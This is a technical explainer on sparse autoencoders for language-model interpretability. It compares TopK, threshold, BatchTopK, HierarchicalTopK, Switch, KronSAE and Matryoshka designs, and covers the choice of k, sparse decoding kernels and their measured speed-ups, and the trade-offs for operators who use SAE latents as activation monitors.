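If one token gives latents A, B, C and D pre-activations of 5.0, 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0, TopK with $k = 2$ and a threshold of 2.8 both activate A and B. If someone deletes A, TopK activates B and C, while the threshold activates only B.

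| Latent | Pre-activation | TopK, all four | TopK without A | Threshold, all four | Threshold without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | active | deleted | active | deleted |
| B | 3.0 | active | active | active | active |
| C | 2.5 | off | active | off | off |
| D | 1.0 | off | off | off | off |

Under TopK, deleting A turns C on in its place. Under the threshold, deleting A doesn't affect the other latents, and C stays off because its pre-activation of 2.5 is below 2.8. Adding a latent with a pre-activation of 4.0 would turn B off under TopK but not under the threshold.

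Gao and colleagues point out that a TopK encoder without a bias is equivalent to JumpReLU with a threshold chosen for each input token so that exactly $k$ latents pass. In the table, this threshold can be anywhere between 2.5 and 3.0 with all four latents, and between 1.0 and 2.5 without A. Finding the threshold requires computing every pre-activation in the dictionary.

With a threshold encoder, a monitor that uses only ten latents needs only ten rows of the encoder matrix. In the Gemma example that is 46,080 operations instead of 302 million, and the ten values are exactly those that the full SAE would produce. A TopK SAE doesn't allow this, because whether a latent with a pre-activation of 3.0 fires depends on how many of the other 65,535 exceed 3.0. With $k = 64$, applying the TopK rule to the ten latents alone would let all ten through on every token.

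The operator can instead convert a finished TopK SAE to a fixed threshold. In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) measured the loss on SAEs trained with 64 active latents on Gemma 2 2B, using a threshold that kept 64 latents active on average. The share of variance explained by the TopK SAE fell from 0.8577 to 0.8511, so FVU rose by about 5%, from 0.142 to 0.149. A BatchTopK SAE explained slightly more variance (0.0013) with a threshold than with exactly 64 latents per token, as expected for a design trained without a fixed count per token.

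A 5% rise in error is small compared with the benefit of being able to compute latents separately. But that figure is an average, and the latents a monitor depends on may change by more or less. After a conversion, the operator should recheck those latents for missed cases and false positives.

### The same budget for every token

TopK gives every token exactly $k$ latents, even though some tokens carry much more information than others. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method and would rather fix only the average number of latents per token.

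A BatchTopK SAE can use a different number of latents for each token. Bussmann and colleagues found that theirs used anywhere from one to more than 80. Many of the lowest counts came from the token that marks the start of each text, whose activation holds little information. A TopK SAE would use its full fixed number of latents on that token too.

Keeping exactly k latents per token can cause both false alarms and missed features. On a simple token, TopK fills the remaining places with the next strongest latents, even if their pre-activations are low, and a monitor attached to one of them may raise a false alarm. On a complex token, TopK may drop a latent with a fairly high pre-activation because many others are stronger. The same pre-activation can therefore trigger a flag in a short, plain sentence but not in a dense one. A fixed threshold removes this dependence on the other latents.

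For the same average number of active latents, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and did less damage to the model's predictions. It also did better than JumpReLU on both measures on GPT-2 Small. On Gemma, it reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at 16, 32 and 64 active latents, but did less damage to predictions only at 16. Bussmann and colleagues didn't test interpretability, but they expected BatchTopK to be about as interpretable as TopK because the designs are so similar.

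Letting the number of active latents vary between tokens loses part of what TopK saves. The average code doesn't get longer, but each record has to store its length, and buffers must have room for tokens with many active latents.

### When k is wrong

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that the number of active latents has a correct value, and that setting it too high or too low damages the latents themselves. Researchers usually treat this number as a free choice between a simpler code and a more accurate one.

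Their argument starts from a case with two features at right angles and an SAE that may use only one latent per token. Suppose the first feature occurs alone on 40% of tokens, both occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest, always with strength 1. If each latent matches one feature, the SAE misses one feature whenever both are present. The squared error on those tokens is 1, so the average over all tokens is 0.4. If the first latent instead points halfway between the two features, it reconstructs the tokens with both features perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 on those with the first alone, so the average falls to 0.2. Training on reconstruction therefore favours the mixed latent, although it no longer matches either feature.

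Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that this pressure exists whenever the two features sometimes occur together and the SAE may use only one latent. They then tested larger cases with artificial data. With five features, two active on average, they started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an average of 1.8 active latents, which BatchTopK permits because it fixes only the average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four, and training added some of that feature's direction to the other four latents. When they reversed the correlation, training subtracted the direction instead. They suggest that in a real model, a latent for French poetry might acquire a meaningless negative component of "Harry Potter".

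In a test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, BatchTopK recovered all the features when the SAE also had 11 active latents. With 18 active latents, it still learned many of them correctly, but with five, every latent mixed features together. The SAE with five active latents had a mean squared error of 2.73, against 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features with the same limit, so comparing them by reconstruction error would have led to choosing the wrong SAE. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also found, on artificial data, that encoders that pick latents one at a time by matching pursuit reconstructed best, but Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best.

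On real models nobody knows the correct value, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain parts of the same features, their directions should overlap more. They computed the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions,

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{1}{\binom{m}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(w_i, w_j)\right|,$$

where $w_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. In the artificial data, this was lowest at the true number of active features. They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the overlap rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and sparse probing scores peaked near the same point. They found that open SAEs with fewer than 100 active latents are very common, and concluded that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

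The figure of 200 is less certain than the mechanism. On the Gemma layer, the overlap stayed almost flat over a wide range of higher values of $k$, so it can rule out a $k$ that is much too low but can't identify the best one, as the paper acknowledges. The paper tests few layers and no ordinary TopK SAEs, although it predicts the same results for them.

The best $k$ also depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues found that a larger $k$ made it easier, up to a point, to find a latent for a known concept, but harder to explain latents by simple patterns of tokens. Balagansky and colleagues likewise found that TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 128 active latents tended to have lower detection scores than those with 32. A latent that fires rarely and on one obvious pattern is easy to explain, but it may cover only part of a concept. Finding the concept matters more for a monitor, which is a reason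 to prefer a larger $k$.

There may not be one correct $k$ for all latents. At 750 active latents on Gemma, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed. They also found that JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high counts of active latents, and suspect this is because JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent while BatchTopK has only one for the whole dictionary. On the artificial data, JumpReLU settled close to the correct count over a wide range of penalties, so having to tune the penalty may be less of a drawback than it seems.

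The best $k$ also depends on the dictionary's width. In the artificial data with 50 features, an SAE with only 25 latents had room for the 25 most frequent features, and an average of 7.6 of those were active at a time. Its latents were cleanest when $k$ was near 7.6 rather than near 11. Someone who trains a narrower dictionary to save computation should also lower $k$.

### Serving cost is a poor reason for a small k

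Raising $k$ adds little computation when the SAE runs. In the Gemma example, going from 72 to 200 active latents adds 0.59 million operations per token to a sparse decoder, or 0.2% of the encoder's operations, and adds none to a monitor without a decoder. Storage, unlike total computation, grows in proportion to $k$, from 288 to 800 bytes per token.

Widening the dictionary is much more expensive. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the normalised reconstruction error of their GPT-4 SAEs at the end of training, with $m$ for the width:

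$$L(m,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln m - 0.042\ln k\,\ln m} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k}$$

For 65,536 latents and $k = 64$, it gives an error of 0.401. Doubling the width reduces this to 0.374, but also doubles the encoder's computation and memory. Doubling $k$ instead reduces the error to 0.362 without changing either. The numbers would differ on another model, and lower error alone doesn't make better latents. But an operator who needs more accurate reconstruction for a given amount of computation should try a larger $k$ before a wider dictionary.

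### Changing k after training

An operator may want a different $k$ from the one used in training, for instance to store shorter codes in an archive. Makhzani and Frey found that a classifier did slightly better when it received somewhat more hidden units than the autoencoder had used in training.

Gao and colleagues tested this on reconstruction. They took a trained TopK SAE, kept $k'$ latents instead of $k$, and measured the error. The error fell steadily as $k'$ rose to $k$, fell slightly further just beyond $k$, and then rose substantially. The additional latents had never been used at that rank during training, so their values didn't help reconstruction. A fixed threshold gave the same error as TopK at counts below $k$ and a higher error at counts above $k$.

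Their remedy, Multi-TopK, adds a second reconstruction error with more active latents to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

With $k = 32$, the SAE is trained to reconstruct each activation from its 32 strongest latents and also, with less weight, from its 128 strongest. The error then kept falling as more latents were used, across the whole tested range, and a fixed threshold worked almost as well as TopK at every count. However, this training slightly raised the error at $k$ itself.

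Balagansky and colleagues extend the idea to every count up to a maximum $K$. If $\hat{x}_j$ is the reconstruction from the $j$ strongest latents, the HierarchicalTopK loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \|x - \hat{x}_j\|_2^2 .$$

The strongest latent must give the best reconstruction it can alone, the second must improve on it, and so on. After a single pass through the encoder, the training program adds the latents' contributions one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and records the error after each. With a specialised GPU routine, a training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for a similarly optimised TopK. Computing the error only after every eighth latent worked just as well.

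On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and one billion training tokens, one HierarchicalTopK SAE with $K = 128$ matched or surpassed separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained for 32, 64 and 128 active latents, each compared at its own count. It also matched or surpassed a set of JumpReLU SAEs with different penalties. But above 128, the BatchTopK SAEs continued to improve up to about 512 active latents, probably because some tokens in their training batches had already used more latents than the average.

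The interpretability results support the same conclusion. The HierarchicalTopK SAE had almost the same detection score with 128 active latents as with 32, whereas the ordinary SAEs tended to score lower at 128. Balagansky and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so small differences in these scores could be noise. Their evidence comes from one layer of one model.

Reducing $k$ on an ordinary SAE also makes some latents almost stop firing, which average error would hide. Balagansky and colleagues counted "almost dead" latents, those that fire on fewer than one token in 100,000. SAEs trained with 128 active latents had similar numbers of them at that setting. At 64 and then 32 active latents, the number grew in all of the SAEs, but more slowly in the HierarchicalTopK one than in the TopK and BatchTopK ones. A latent that usually ranks between 33rd and 128th drops out when only 32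 places remain, and a monitor attached to it stops working.

A smaller $k$ saves little computation at serving time, so an adjustable SAE is more useful for reducing storage and memory. A server can save 128 latents per token in order of strength, and later read only the first 32 for a quick search. An operator who wants codes at three levels of detail can keep one encoder in memory instead of three, which takes 302 MB instead of 906 MB. Balagansky and colleagues found virtually no change in explained variance when they ran the HierarchicalTopK SAE with a fixed threshold instead of TopK.

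### Training for one deployment budget

An operator who already knows which $k$ the server will use still has to train the best SAE for it. Hard selection makes this difficult because latents outside the top $k$ get no training signal from that token. When Makhzani and Frey trained with a small $k$, a few units were selected early and strengthened by training, and the others never recovered. To avoid this, they started with $k = 100$ and lowered it to 15 over the first half of training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments also support lowering $k$ during training. An SAE that started with too many active latents and came down to the correct number learned the true features, but one that started with too few and went up did not fully recover.

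Antczak, Wojciechowicz and colleagues (2026), in *LaPrune*, soften the selection instead of changing $k$. During training, they multiply each pre-activation $r_i$ by a weight $p_i$ between 0 and 1, which rises smoothly as $r_i$ passes a cutoff. Two conditions fix the cutoff and the steepness of the rise:

$$\sum_i p_i = k, \qquad \sum_i p_i^2 = \big[a + (1-a)\gamma\big]\,k, \qquad a = \frac{k}{m}.$$

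During training, the latents' soft weights sum to the budget $k$, and $\gamma$ sets how close each weight is to a yes-or-no choice. With $\gamma = 0$, all $m$ latents have weight $k/m$. With $\gamma = 1$, the $k$ largest have weight 1 and the rest have 0. Between these extremes, latents just below the cutoff still receive a training signal. At deployment, ordinary TopK replaces the soft weights, so the server does the same work as for any other TopK SAE, and the latents still compete for the $k$ active places.

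They tested it on activations from ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 4,096 latents and 32 active at deployment. Over eight runs, training with $\gamma = 0.9$ gave an average FVU of 0.346, against 1.155 for training with hard selection. A linear classifier reading the codes identified the image's class 57.2% of the time, against 46.9% with hard selection. However, the baseline is weak, since an FVU above 1 is worse than predicting the average activation every time. Neither SAE had the extra loss term that Gao and colleagues use to revive latents that have stopped firing. A comparison with Gao and colleagues' full recipe on a language model would show whether soft selection still helps.

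## How much time do sparse kernels save?

A kernel is a routine that runs on a GPU, and a sparse kernel multiplies only the non-zero entries of the code. Replacing an SAE's dense decoder with a sparse kernel can make decoding more than ten times faster. But the whole SAE can become at most about twice as fast, because the encoder does half of the original work and stays dense.

### How a sparse decoder works

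Take a batch of two tokens and a dictionary of eight latents, numbered 0 to 7. On the first token, latent 2 has the value 1.5 and latent 5 has the value 0.5. On the second, latents 0, 2 and 7 have the values 2.0, 1.0 and 3.0. A dense decoder processes all 16 entries, including the 11 zeros. A sparse decoder works in four steps:

1. Count the non-zero entries for each token, here 2 and 3.
2. Write the positions of these entries into one list (2, 5, 0, 2, 7) and their values into another (1.5, 0.5, 2.0, 1.0, 3.0).
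3. Keep a running total of the counts (0, 2, 5), which marks where each token's entries begin and end. Programmers call this format compressed sparse row, or CSR.
4. For each token, fetch the decoder directions at the listed positions, multiply each by its value and add them up. The first token's reconstruction is $1.5\,w_2 + 0.5\,w_5 + b_{\text{dec}}$, where $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$.

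Each direction is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, but many programs store a matrix row by row, which scatters a column's numbers across memory. Gao and colleagues therefore store the decoder transposed, so the GPU can read each direction in one continuous stretch.

An exact sparse decoder computes the same sum as a dense one, apart from rounding differences that arise because the GPU adds the terms in a different order. In one test on five released SAEs, the largest difference was about four millionths. The sparse decoder therefore loses no interpretive fidelity, and it can't change which latents fire, because the encoder selects them before the decoder runs.

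### The sixfold figure is for training

Gao and colleagues wrote two main kernels to train their largest SAEs. One multiplies a dense matrix by a sparse one. The other multiplies two dense matrices but computes only selected entries of the product.

*Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) lists six major computations in a training step. The first kernel handles three of them: the decoder's forward pass, the decoder's gradient and the encoder's gradient. The second kernel handles the latent gradient, which measures how the error changes with each latent's value, because training needs it only for the active latents. The fifth is the gradient of a bias that the SAE subtracts before encoding. The program sums the batch's gradients first, so it multiplies by the encoder's weights once instead of once per token. Only the encoder's forward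 pass stays dense. If all six take equal time and five are cut to almost none, training runs up to six times faster, the theoretical limit that Gao and colleagues give.

Serving involves only two of these computations, the forward passes of the encoder and the decoder. If they take times $E$ and $D$ with dense multiplication, and a sparse kernel reduces $D$ to $D'$, then

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{E + D}{E + D'} \le 1 + \frac{D}{E}.$$

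The two matrices have the same number of entries, so $D$ is about equal to $E$ and the limit is about 2.

Optimizing the decoder kernel further would save little time, even in training. Balagansky and colleagues sped up Gao and colleagues' version by computing the reconstruction error inside the kernel. With 65,536 latents, 128 of them active, this cut a training step from 10.48 to 9.92 milliseconds, or about 5%. A server wouldn't get this speedup because it doesn't compute a training loss.

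Sparse kernels can save more time when the decoder is larger than the encoder. Google's *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* (2025) describes multi-layer models whose decoder connects every pair of layers. With dense multiplication, the number of operations grows with the square of the number of layers, but a variant of Gao and colleagues' kernels made the growth roughly linear. If each of 26 layers had one encoder matrix and 26 decoder matrices of the same size, sparse decoding could make inference up to 27 times as fast. But the kernels don't shrink the weights, and Google had to split the decoder across many devices.

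### Timings on a consumer GPU

A developer's 2026 benchmark timed sparse decoders for JumpReLU SAEs on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The kernels are written in Triton, a language for GPU routines. The main test used 65,536 latents, activation vectors with 768 entries and a batch of 32 tokens. The table compares sparse and dense multiplication when the lists of positions and values already exist. The middle column gives the number of directions the kernel fetches, counting repeats, as a share of the dictionary.

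| Active latents per token | Directions fetched for 32 tokens | Speed relative to dense |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.8% | 25.5× |
| 64 | 3.1% | 12.8× |
| 256 | 12.5% | 5.0× |
| 1,024 | 50% | 1.7× |
| 4,096 | 200% | 0.6× |

With 64 active latents, the sparse kernel does about a thousandth of the arithmetic but is only 12.8 times as fast. Most of the difference is due to memory traffic, which is the bottleneck for small batches. The dense kernel reads the whole matrix once for all 32 tokens, while the sparse kernel fetches directions separately for each token. With 4,096 active latents per token, the sparse kernel makes 131,072 fetches from a dictionary of 65,536 directions, so it is slower than the dense kernel despite doing far less arithmetic. SAEs normally have far fewer active latents.

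The speedup also shrinks as the batch grows. With 64 active latents, it fell from 12.8 times at 32 tokens to 7.7 times at 256. The earlier Gemma example gives a rough estimate for very large batches, assuming a chip that does 300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte. On that chip, the dense decoder's 302 million operations per token take as long as moving 1 MB. The sparse decoder does 900 times fewer operations but moves 0.33 MB of directions per token, so it is only about three times as fast. Caching frequently used directions close to the processor would increase the speedup.

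### Building the list takes time

A JumpReLU encoder normally outputs a long vector that is mostly zeros, so the server has to build the lists before it can use the sparse kernel. The developer's two ways of building them gave very different times in the same test with 64 active latents, where dense decoding took 0.288 milliseconds.

The exact method counts each token's active latents and reserves only the memory they need. The CPU can't reserve that memory until the GPU finishes counting. Decoding took 0.151 milliseconds in total, only 1.9 times as fast as dense decoding. The multiplication took up about 15% of the 0.151 milliseconds.

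The fixed method reserves the same number of slots for every token, 512 by default, so the CPU doesn't have to wait. Decoding took 0.041 milliseconds, which is 7.0 times as fast as dense decoding. However, if a token has more active latents than slots, the kernel drops the extra ones without an error message. Blocks of the GPU program fill slots in whatever order they reach that step, so the dropped latents aren't necessarily the weakest and could differ between runs.

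When this happens, the decoder in the published code also reads past the end of one token's slots into the next token's, because the code caps the slots but not the count of active latents. On a server that batches several users' text, one user's reconstruction could then include latents from another user's token.

An optional check compares the largest count with the number of slots and raises an error if the count is higher. The check makes the CPU wait again, which reduces the speed-up from 7.0 to 2.5. Extra slots use little memory. For a batch of 1,024 tokens with 1,024 slots each, the fixed method used 7.8 MB more than the exact one, in a process that used about 480 MB. An operator who turns the check off should therefore reserve many more slots than any token in a large sample uses.

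A TopK SAE avoids the problem because its lists have a known length. A server that passes these lists directly to the decoder should get close to the speed-up of the multiplication alone.

### Speed-ups above the limit

The same benchmark reports "end-to-end" speed-ups far above the limit of 2 for released SAEs. With the fixed method and no check, an SAE with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B ran 11.3 times as fast, and one with 262,144 latents ran 22.6 times as fast. The developer describes replacing only the decoder's multiplication in the SAE's forward pass. If the timer covered the whole pass, a speed-up of 22.6 would require the dense decoder to take more than 21 times as long as everything else combined, including the encoder, whose matrix is the same size.

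The description doesn't specify what was timed, but the other measurements suggest it was only the decoding step. Scaling up the smaller test gives estimated speed-ups of about 9 and 19 for decoding alone, fairly close to the reported 11.3 and 22.6. With an equally large dense encoder included, the estimates fall to 1.8 and 1.9. These estimates assume that the batch again had 32 tokens, that dense decoding time grows in proportion to the size of the matrix, that sparse multiplication time grows with the number and length of the directions fetched, and that list-building time grows with the width.

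*Flash-SAE* (2026), a separate project, measured the decoder alone and the full forward pass on an RTX 4070, with 65,536 latents (64 active), activation vectors of 4,096 entries and 1,024 tokens per batch. Its sparse decoder was 13.6 times as fast as standard PyTorch code, and the full forward pass was 1.78 times as fast. If the encoder and decoder had originally taken equal time, speeding up only the decoder by that much would make the full pass $2/(1 + 1/13.6)$, or 1.86, times as fast. This is also one developer's own benchmark, but its two results are consistent with each other and with the twofold limit.

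The gain is even smaller when the language model's own computation is included. For Gemma 2 2B, switching one layer's SAE from dense to sparse decoding cuts the combined operation count of model and SAE from about 5.8 to 5.5 billion per token, or 5%. With an encoder and a decoder on all 26 layers, the switch cuts the total from about 20.9 to 13.1 billion, which would make inference up to 1.6 times as fast.

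### Combining encoding with selection

Once the decoder is sparse, the encoder takes almost all the time. *Flash-SAE* uses a fused encoder kernel, which computes the pre-activations and selects the $k$ largest in one kernel instead of two. It returns only the positions and values of those $k$, so the full vector of pre-activations never goes to the GPU's main memory. The kernel still computes every pre-activation. In the earlier estimate for a large batch, writing and rereading the full vector took about a quarter as long as the encoder's arithmetic, so skipping those transfers would make encoding at most about 1.25 times as fast. *Flash-SAE* describes the encoder's gains as modest.

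Fusion is harder for TopK than for a fixed threshold. A GPU divides a large multiplication into tiles, each covering some of the latents. TopK then needs a final comparison of candidates from different tiles, as it did with the shards of Gao and colleagues' largest SAE. A fixed threshold can be applied within each tile, so it doesn't need this step.

Approximate selection reduces the number of candidates for the top $k$. *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K* (2025) studies a method that divides the values into groups, keeps the largest few in each, and picks the top $k$ from those. The method was designed for TPUs, Google's AI chips, whose main units multiply matrices quickly but don't sort, so selection can take longer than the multiplication that produced the values. The improved method made selection faster than the multiplication, and made the two steps together 6.7 times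 as fast. An SAE server on GPUs would gain less if selection takes only a small part of its time.

Approximate selection can miss active latents, but keeping more candidates per group can make this rare. Suppose a token's 64 strongest latents fall at random into 1,024 groups of 64. Keeping only the largest latent in each group would miss about two of them on average, while keeping the largest two would miss about one every 25 tokens. Keeping two per group still leaves only 2,048 candidates to compare, instead of 65,536 pre-activations.

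A simpler rule uses exactly $k$ groups and keeps the largest value in each, with no final comparison. The SAE training library from the research group EleutherAI, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, lists an activation function called GroupMax among its experimental features. Applying such a rule with 64 groups to an existing TopK SAE would discard about 36% of the 64 strongest latents, because they would share a group with a stronger one. The SAE therefore has to be trained with the group rule.

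Lower precision speeds up the dense multiplication itself. The interpretability company Goodfire trained SAEs with eleven combinations of number formats on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B. Storing the weights and multiplying the matrices in low precision caused essentially no loss of quality. Storing the optimizer's running averages in low precision did reduce quality, but a server doesn't need those. Going from 16 to 8 bits per weight would halve the encoder's memory in the Gemma example from 302 to 151 MB. However, these SAEs were trained in low precision from the start, so an operator who rounds the weights of a finished SAE should check how many latents near their thresholds change.

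### Skipping part of the encoder

Larger savings require an encoder that doesn't compute every pre-activation. One approach is to sort the encoder's rows into clusters. With 256 clusters of 256 rows, a server could compare the activation with each cluster's centre, then search the 16 best matches for the latents with the largest pre-activations. This takes 4,352 dot products instead of 65,536, but misses any active latent in the other 240 clusters. It also suits GPUs poorly, because different tokens in a batch need different clusters, which splits one large multiplication into many small ones.

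A Switch SAE learns the division during training. Mudide and colleagues split the dictionary into $N$ smaller TopK SAEs, called experts. A small router computes a probability for each expert,

$$p(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{router}}(x - b_{\text{router}})\big),$$

and sends the activation only to the most probable one. The SAE multiplies that expert's output by its probability, which lets the router learn along with the experts, and an extra loss term encourages the router to use all experts equally. With eight experts, the encoder in the Gemma example needs about 38 million operations per token instead of 302 million. All eight experts still have to be in memory, so the encoder takes up 302 MB as before. For a single token, the server reads only one eighth of these weights, but a large batch usually needs all the experts and therefore all the weights.

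This saving reduces fidelity. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents, eight experts and 64 active latents, the share of variance explained fell from 0.961 for a plain TopK SAE to 0.955. The unexplained share (FVU) therefore rose by about 15%, while loss recovered fell only from 0.991 to 0.989. Fidelity fell further outside the residual stream. On the attention output of GPT-2's layer 8, loss recovered fell from 0.938 to 0.848. Mudide and colleagues attribute much of the drop in fidelity to duplication, because features that occur in many kinds of text have to appear in several experts. In their GPT-2 tests, 5 to 10% of latents had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary, against none in the TopK SAE. In a detection test, judges recognised more of the passages on which a latent fired than they did for a TopK SAE of equal width, but they also gave more false positives.

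Duplicates make monitoring more work. A latent can't fire when the router picks a different expert, so an operator has to find the copies of a concept in every expert and watch them all. If the operator misses one, the monitor won't detect the concept through that copy in texts that go to its expert. Mudide and colleagues also warn that duplicates may complicate steering, but they didn't test this. If memory is plentiful, the same design can enlarge the dictionary instead of reducing the encoder's computation. On GPT-2, eight experts of 24,576 latents each took about as much computation as one TopK SAE of 24,576. They reconstructed activations better and had similar detection scores.

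KronSAE, which forms each latent from a pair of intermediate units, computes every latent but uses less computation for each one. Kurochkin and colleagues divide the units into $h$ groups, each with $a$ units of one kind and $b$ of another. If a pair has projections $u$ and $v$, its latent has the value $\sqrt{uv}$ when both are positive and zero otherwise. The encoder needs $h(a+b)$ projections for $hab$ latents, so it does $(a+b)/(ab)$ times the work of a dense encoder. This is one half for $a = b = 4$ and one quarter for $a = b = 8$. With $a = 1$, the encoder does slightly more work than a dense one, and this was the setting that matched TopK's reconstruction on two of the three layers tested. The small loss of explained variance mentioned earlier comes from the settings that save computation.

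On Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 latents, KronSAE tended to have less feature absorption than TopK, and its detection and fuzzing scores were at least as high as TopK's when $a$ was at least 2. KronSAE's intermediate units are harder to interpret than its latents. One unit fired on the suffix "-like", on compass directions and on spiritual ideas. Paired with a unit for regions and locations, it produced a latent for directional terms that mark geographical areas. A monitor should therefore use the latents rather than the units.

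KronSAE worked less well with a threshold than with TopK, although a threshold would let a monitor compute a single latent from only two projections. At 32 active latents, explained variance with JumpReLU was 0.790 for KronSAE and 0.813 for an ordinary SAE. With TopK, it was 0.814 for KronSAE and 0.809 for an ordinary SAE. Kurochkin and colleagues timed only training steps, so the gain in serving time is uncertain. They also put their encoder inside a Switch SAE with eight experts, and in most configurations it reconstructed activations as well as the plain Switch SAE. With half as many projections in each expert, this encoder would need about 19 million operations per token in the Gemma example, one sixteenth of the dense encoder's 302 million.

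## How does Matryoshka training produce a dictionary that can be cut short?

A Matryoshka SAE keeps the ordinary encoder and decoder, whereas Switch SAEs and KronSAE change the encoder's structure to reduce its computation. Matryoshka training orders the latents with the most widely useful first, so an operator can keep the first few thousand and delete the rest.

### From embeddings to dictionaries

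Matryoshka training is named after Russian nesting dolls and based on Matryoshka representation learning, which Kusupati and colleagues developed for embeddings. An embedding is a vector that represents an item, such as an image or a document, so that a program can search or classify it. The loss function in that method measures how well the vector works both in full and when cut to its first part. A program with little computing power can then use, for example, only the first 64 of 512 numbers.

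*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) applied this idea to SAEs to preserve general concepts in wide dictionaries, rather than to save compute. Ordinary SAEs tend to lose these concepts as they grow. A latent for punctuation may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. Or the general latent may survive but fail to fire on some punctuation marks because more specific latents have taken them over, which is called feature absorption. The pressure to use few latents also favours merging independent concepts, so an SAE may learn "red triangle" instead of "red" and "triangle".

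Researchers usually dealt with this by training SAEs of several widths and testing each one, which takes a lot of compute. Bussmann and colleagues wanted a single SAE with both general and specific latents.

### The nested loss

The designer chooses a series of widths $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last of which is the full width $m$. For each token, the SAE computes its code once, selecting the active latents from the whole dictionary. It then reconstructs the activation from each prefix of the code:

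$$\hat{x}_i = W_{\text{dec}}^{(1:m_i)}\, f(x)_{1:m_i} + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2 + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $W_{\text{dec}}^{(1:m_i)}$ contains the first $m_i$ columns of the decoder, and the last term revives dead latents, as in Gao and colleagues' recipe. In the main experiment, the prefixes have 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Each of the first 2,048 latents contributes to all five reconstructions, so it has to be useful with or without the later ones. A latent after position 30,720 contributes only to the last reconstruction.

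HierarchicalTopK also sums the errors of several reconstructions, but it ranks the latents by strength separately for each token. This shortens the code but leaves the encoder at full size. A Matryoshka SAE keeps its latents in the same order for every token, so an operator can delete the end of the dictionary.

With fixed prefixes, the latents within a group have no particular order. Cutting the dictionary at 4,096 would keep an arbitrary half of the second group, and no term in the loss trains that half to work without the other. Drawing new prefix lengths at random for every batch should give a more gradual order. Bussmann and colleagues compared the two methods on SAEs with about 16,000 latents and used fixed prefixes, because random ones did about as well on most measures and slightly worse on sparse probing and SCR.

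Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer than ordinary training. The program adds each group's contribution to a running total, so it doesn't have to restart the decoding for each prefix. At full width, the finished SAE takes as much compute to run as any other SAE of that size.

Using fewer prefixes makes the result more like an ordinary SAE. In shorter training runs, three prefixes gave higher loss recovered than five but more absorption. Ten gave slightly less absorption than five, but much lower loss recovered and less interpretable latents. Giving larger groups more weight in the loss brought the model's predictions back to the level of BatchTopK, but again increased absorption.

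### Why general latents come first

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) illustrates absorption with an SAE that learns "animal except dog" and "dog" instead of "animal" and "dog". If we add cats, the example has a parent concept with two children, and we can use it to calculate what the nested loss changes.

Suppose half of all tokens concern animals in general, a quarter concern dogs and a quarter concern cats. The activation is $v$ for animals in general, $v + r_{\text{dog}}$ for dogs and $v + r_{\text{cat}}$ for cats, where $v$, $r_{\text{dog}}$ and $r_{\text{cat}}$ are orthogonal unit vectors. The SAE has three latents and no bias, and the training loss adds 0.2 for each active latent.

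An absorbed dictionary has one latent for each kind of token, so its "animal" latent is off for dogs and cats. It reconstructs every token perfectly with one active latent, giving a loss of 0.2. A hierarchical dictionary has a latent for $v$, which fires on every token, and one each for $r_{\text{dog}}$ and $r_{\text{cat}}$. It also reconstructs every token perfectly, but it needs 1.5 active latents on average, giving a loss of 0.3. Ordinary training therefore favours the absorbed dictionary.

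Now add a prefix that contains only the first latent.

| Dictionary | Cost with all three latents | Error from the first latent alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Hierarchical, "animal" first | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Hierarchical, "dog" first | 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.55 |

In the absorbed dictionary, the first latent reconstructs nothing on tokens where another latent fires in its place. In the hierarchical dictionary, the first latent is a general "animal" latent that reconstructs what all the animal tokens share, so only the details specific to dogs and cats are missing. The nested loss therefore favours a dictionary whose general latent comes first and fires on every example of the concept.

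Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a tree of features, in which each child feature appeared only with its parent. The parent latents in an ordinary SAE turned off when a child feature was present, while those in a Matryoshka SAE with the same number of latents stayed on.

They found the same pattern in a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the SAE had a separate latent for "Lily", and the general latent no longer fired on that name. A Matryoshka SAE with about 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" but kept its general latent for female words.

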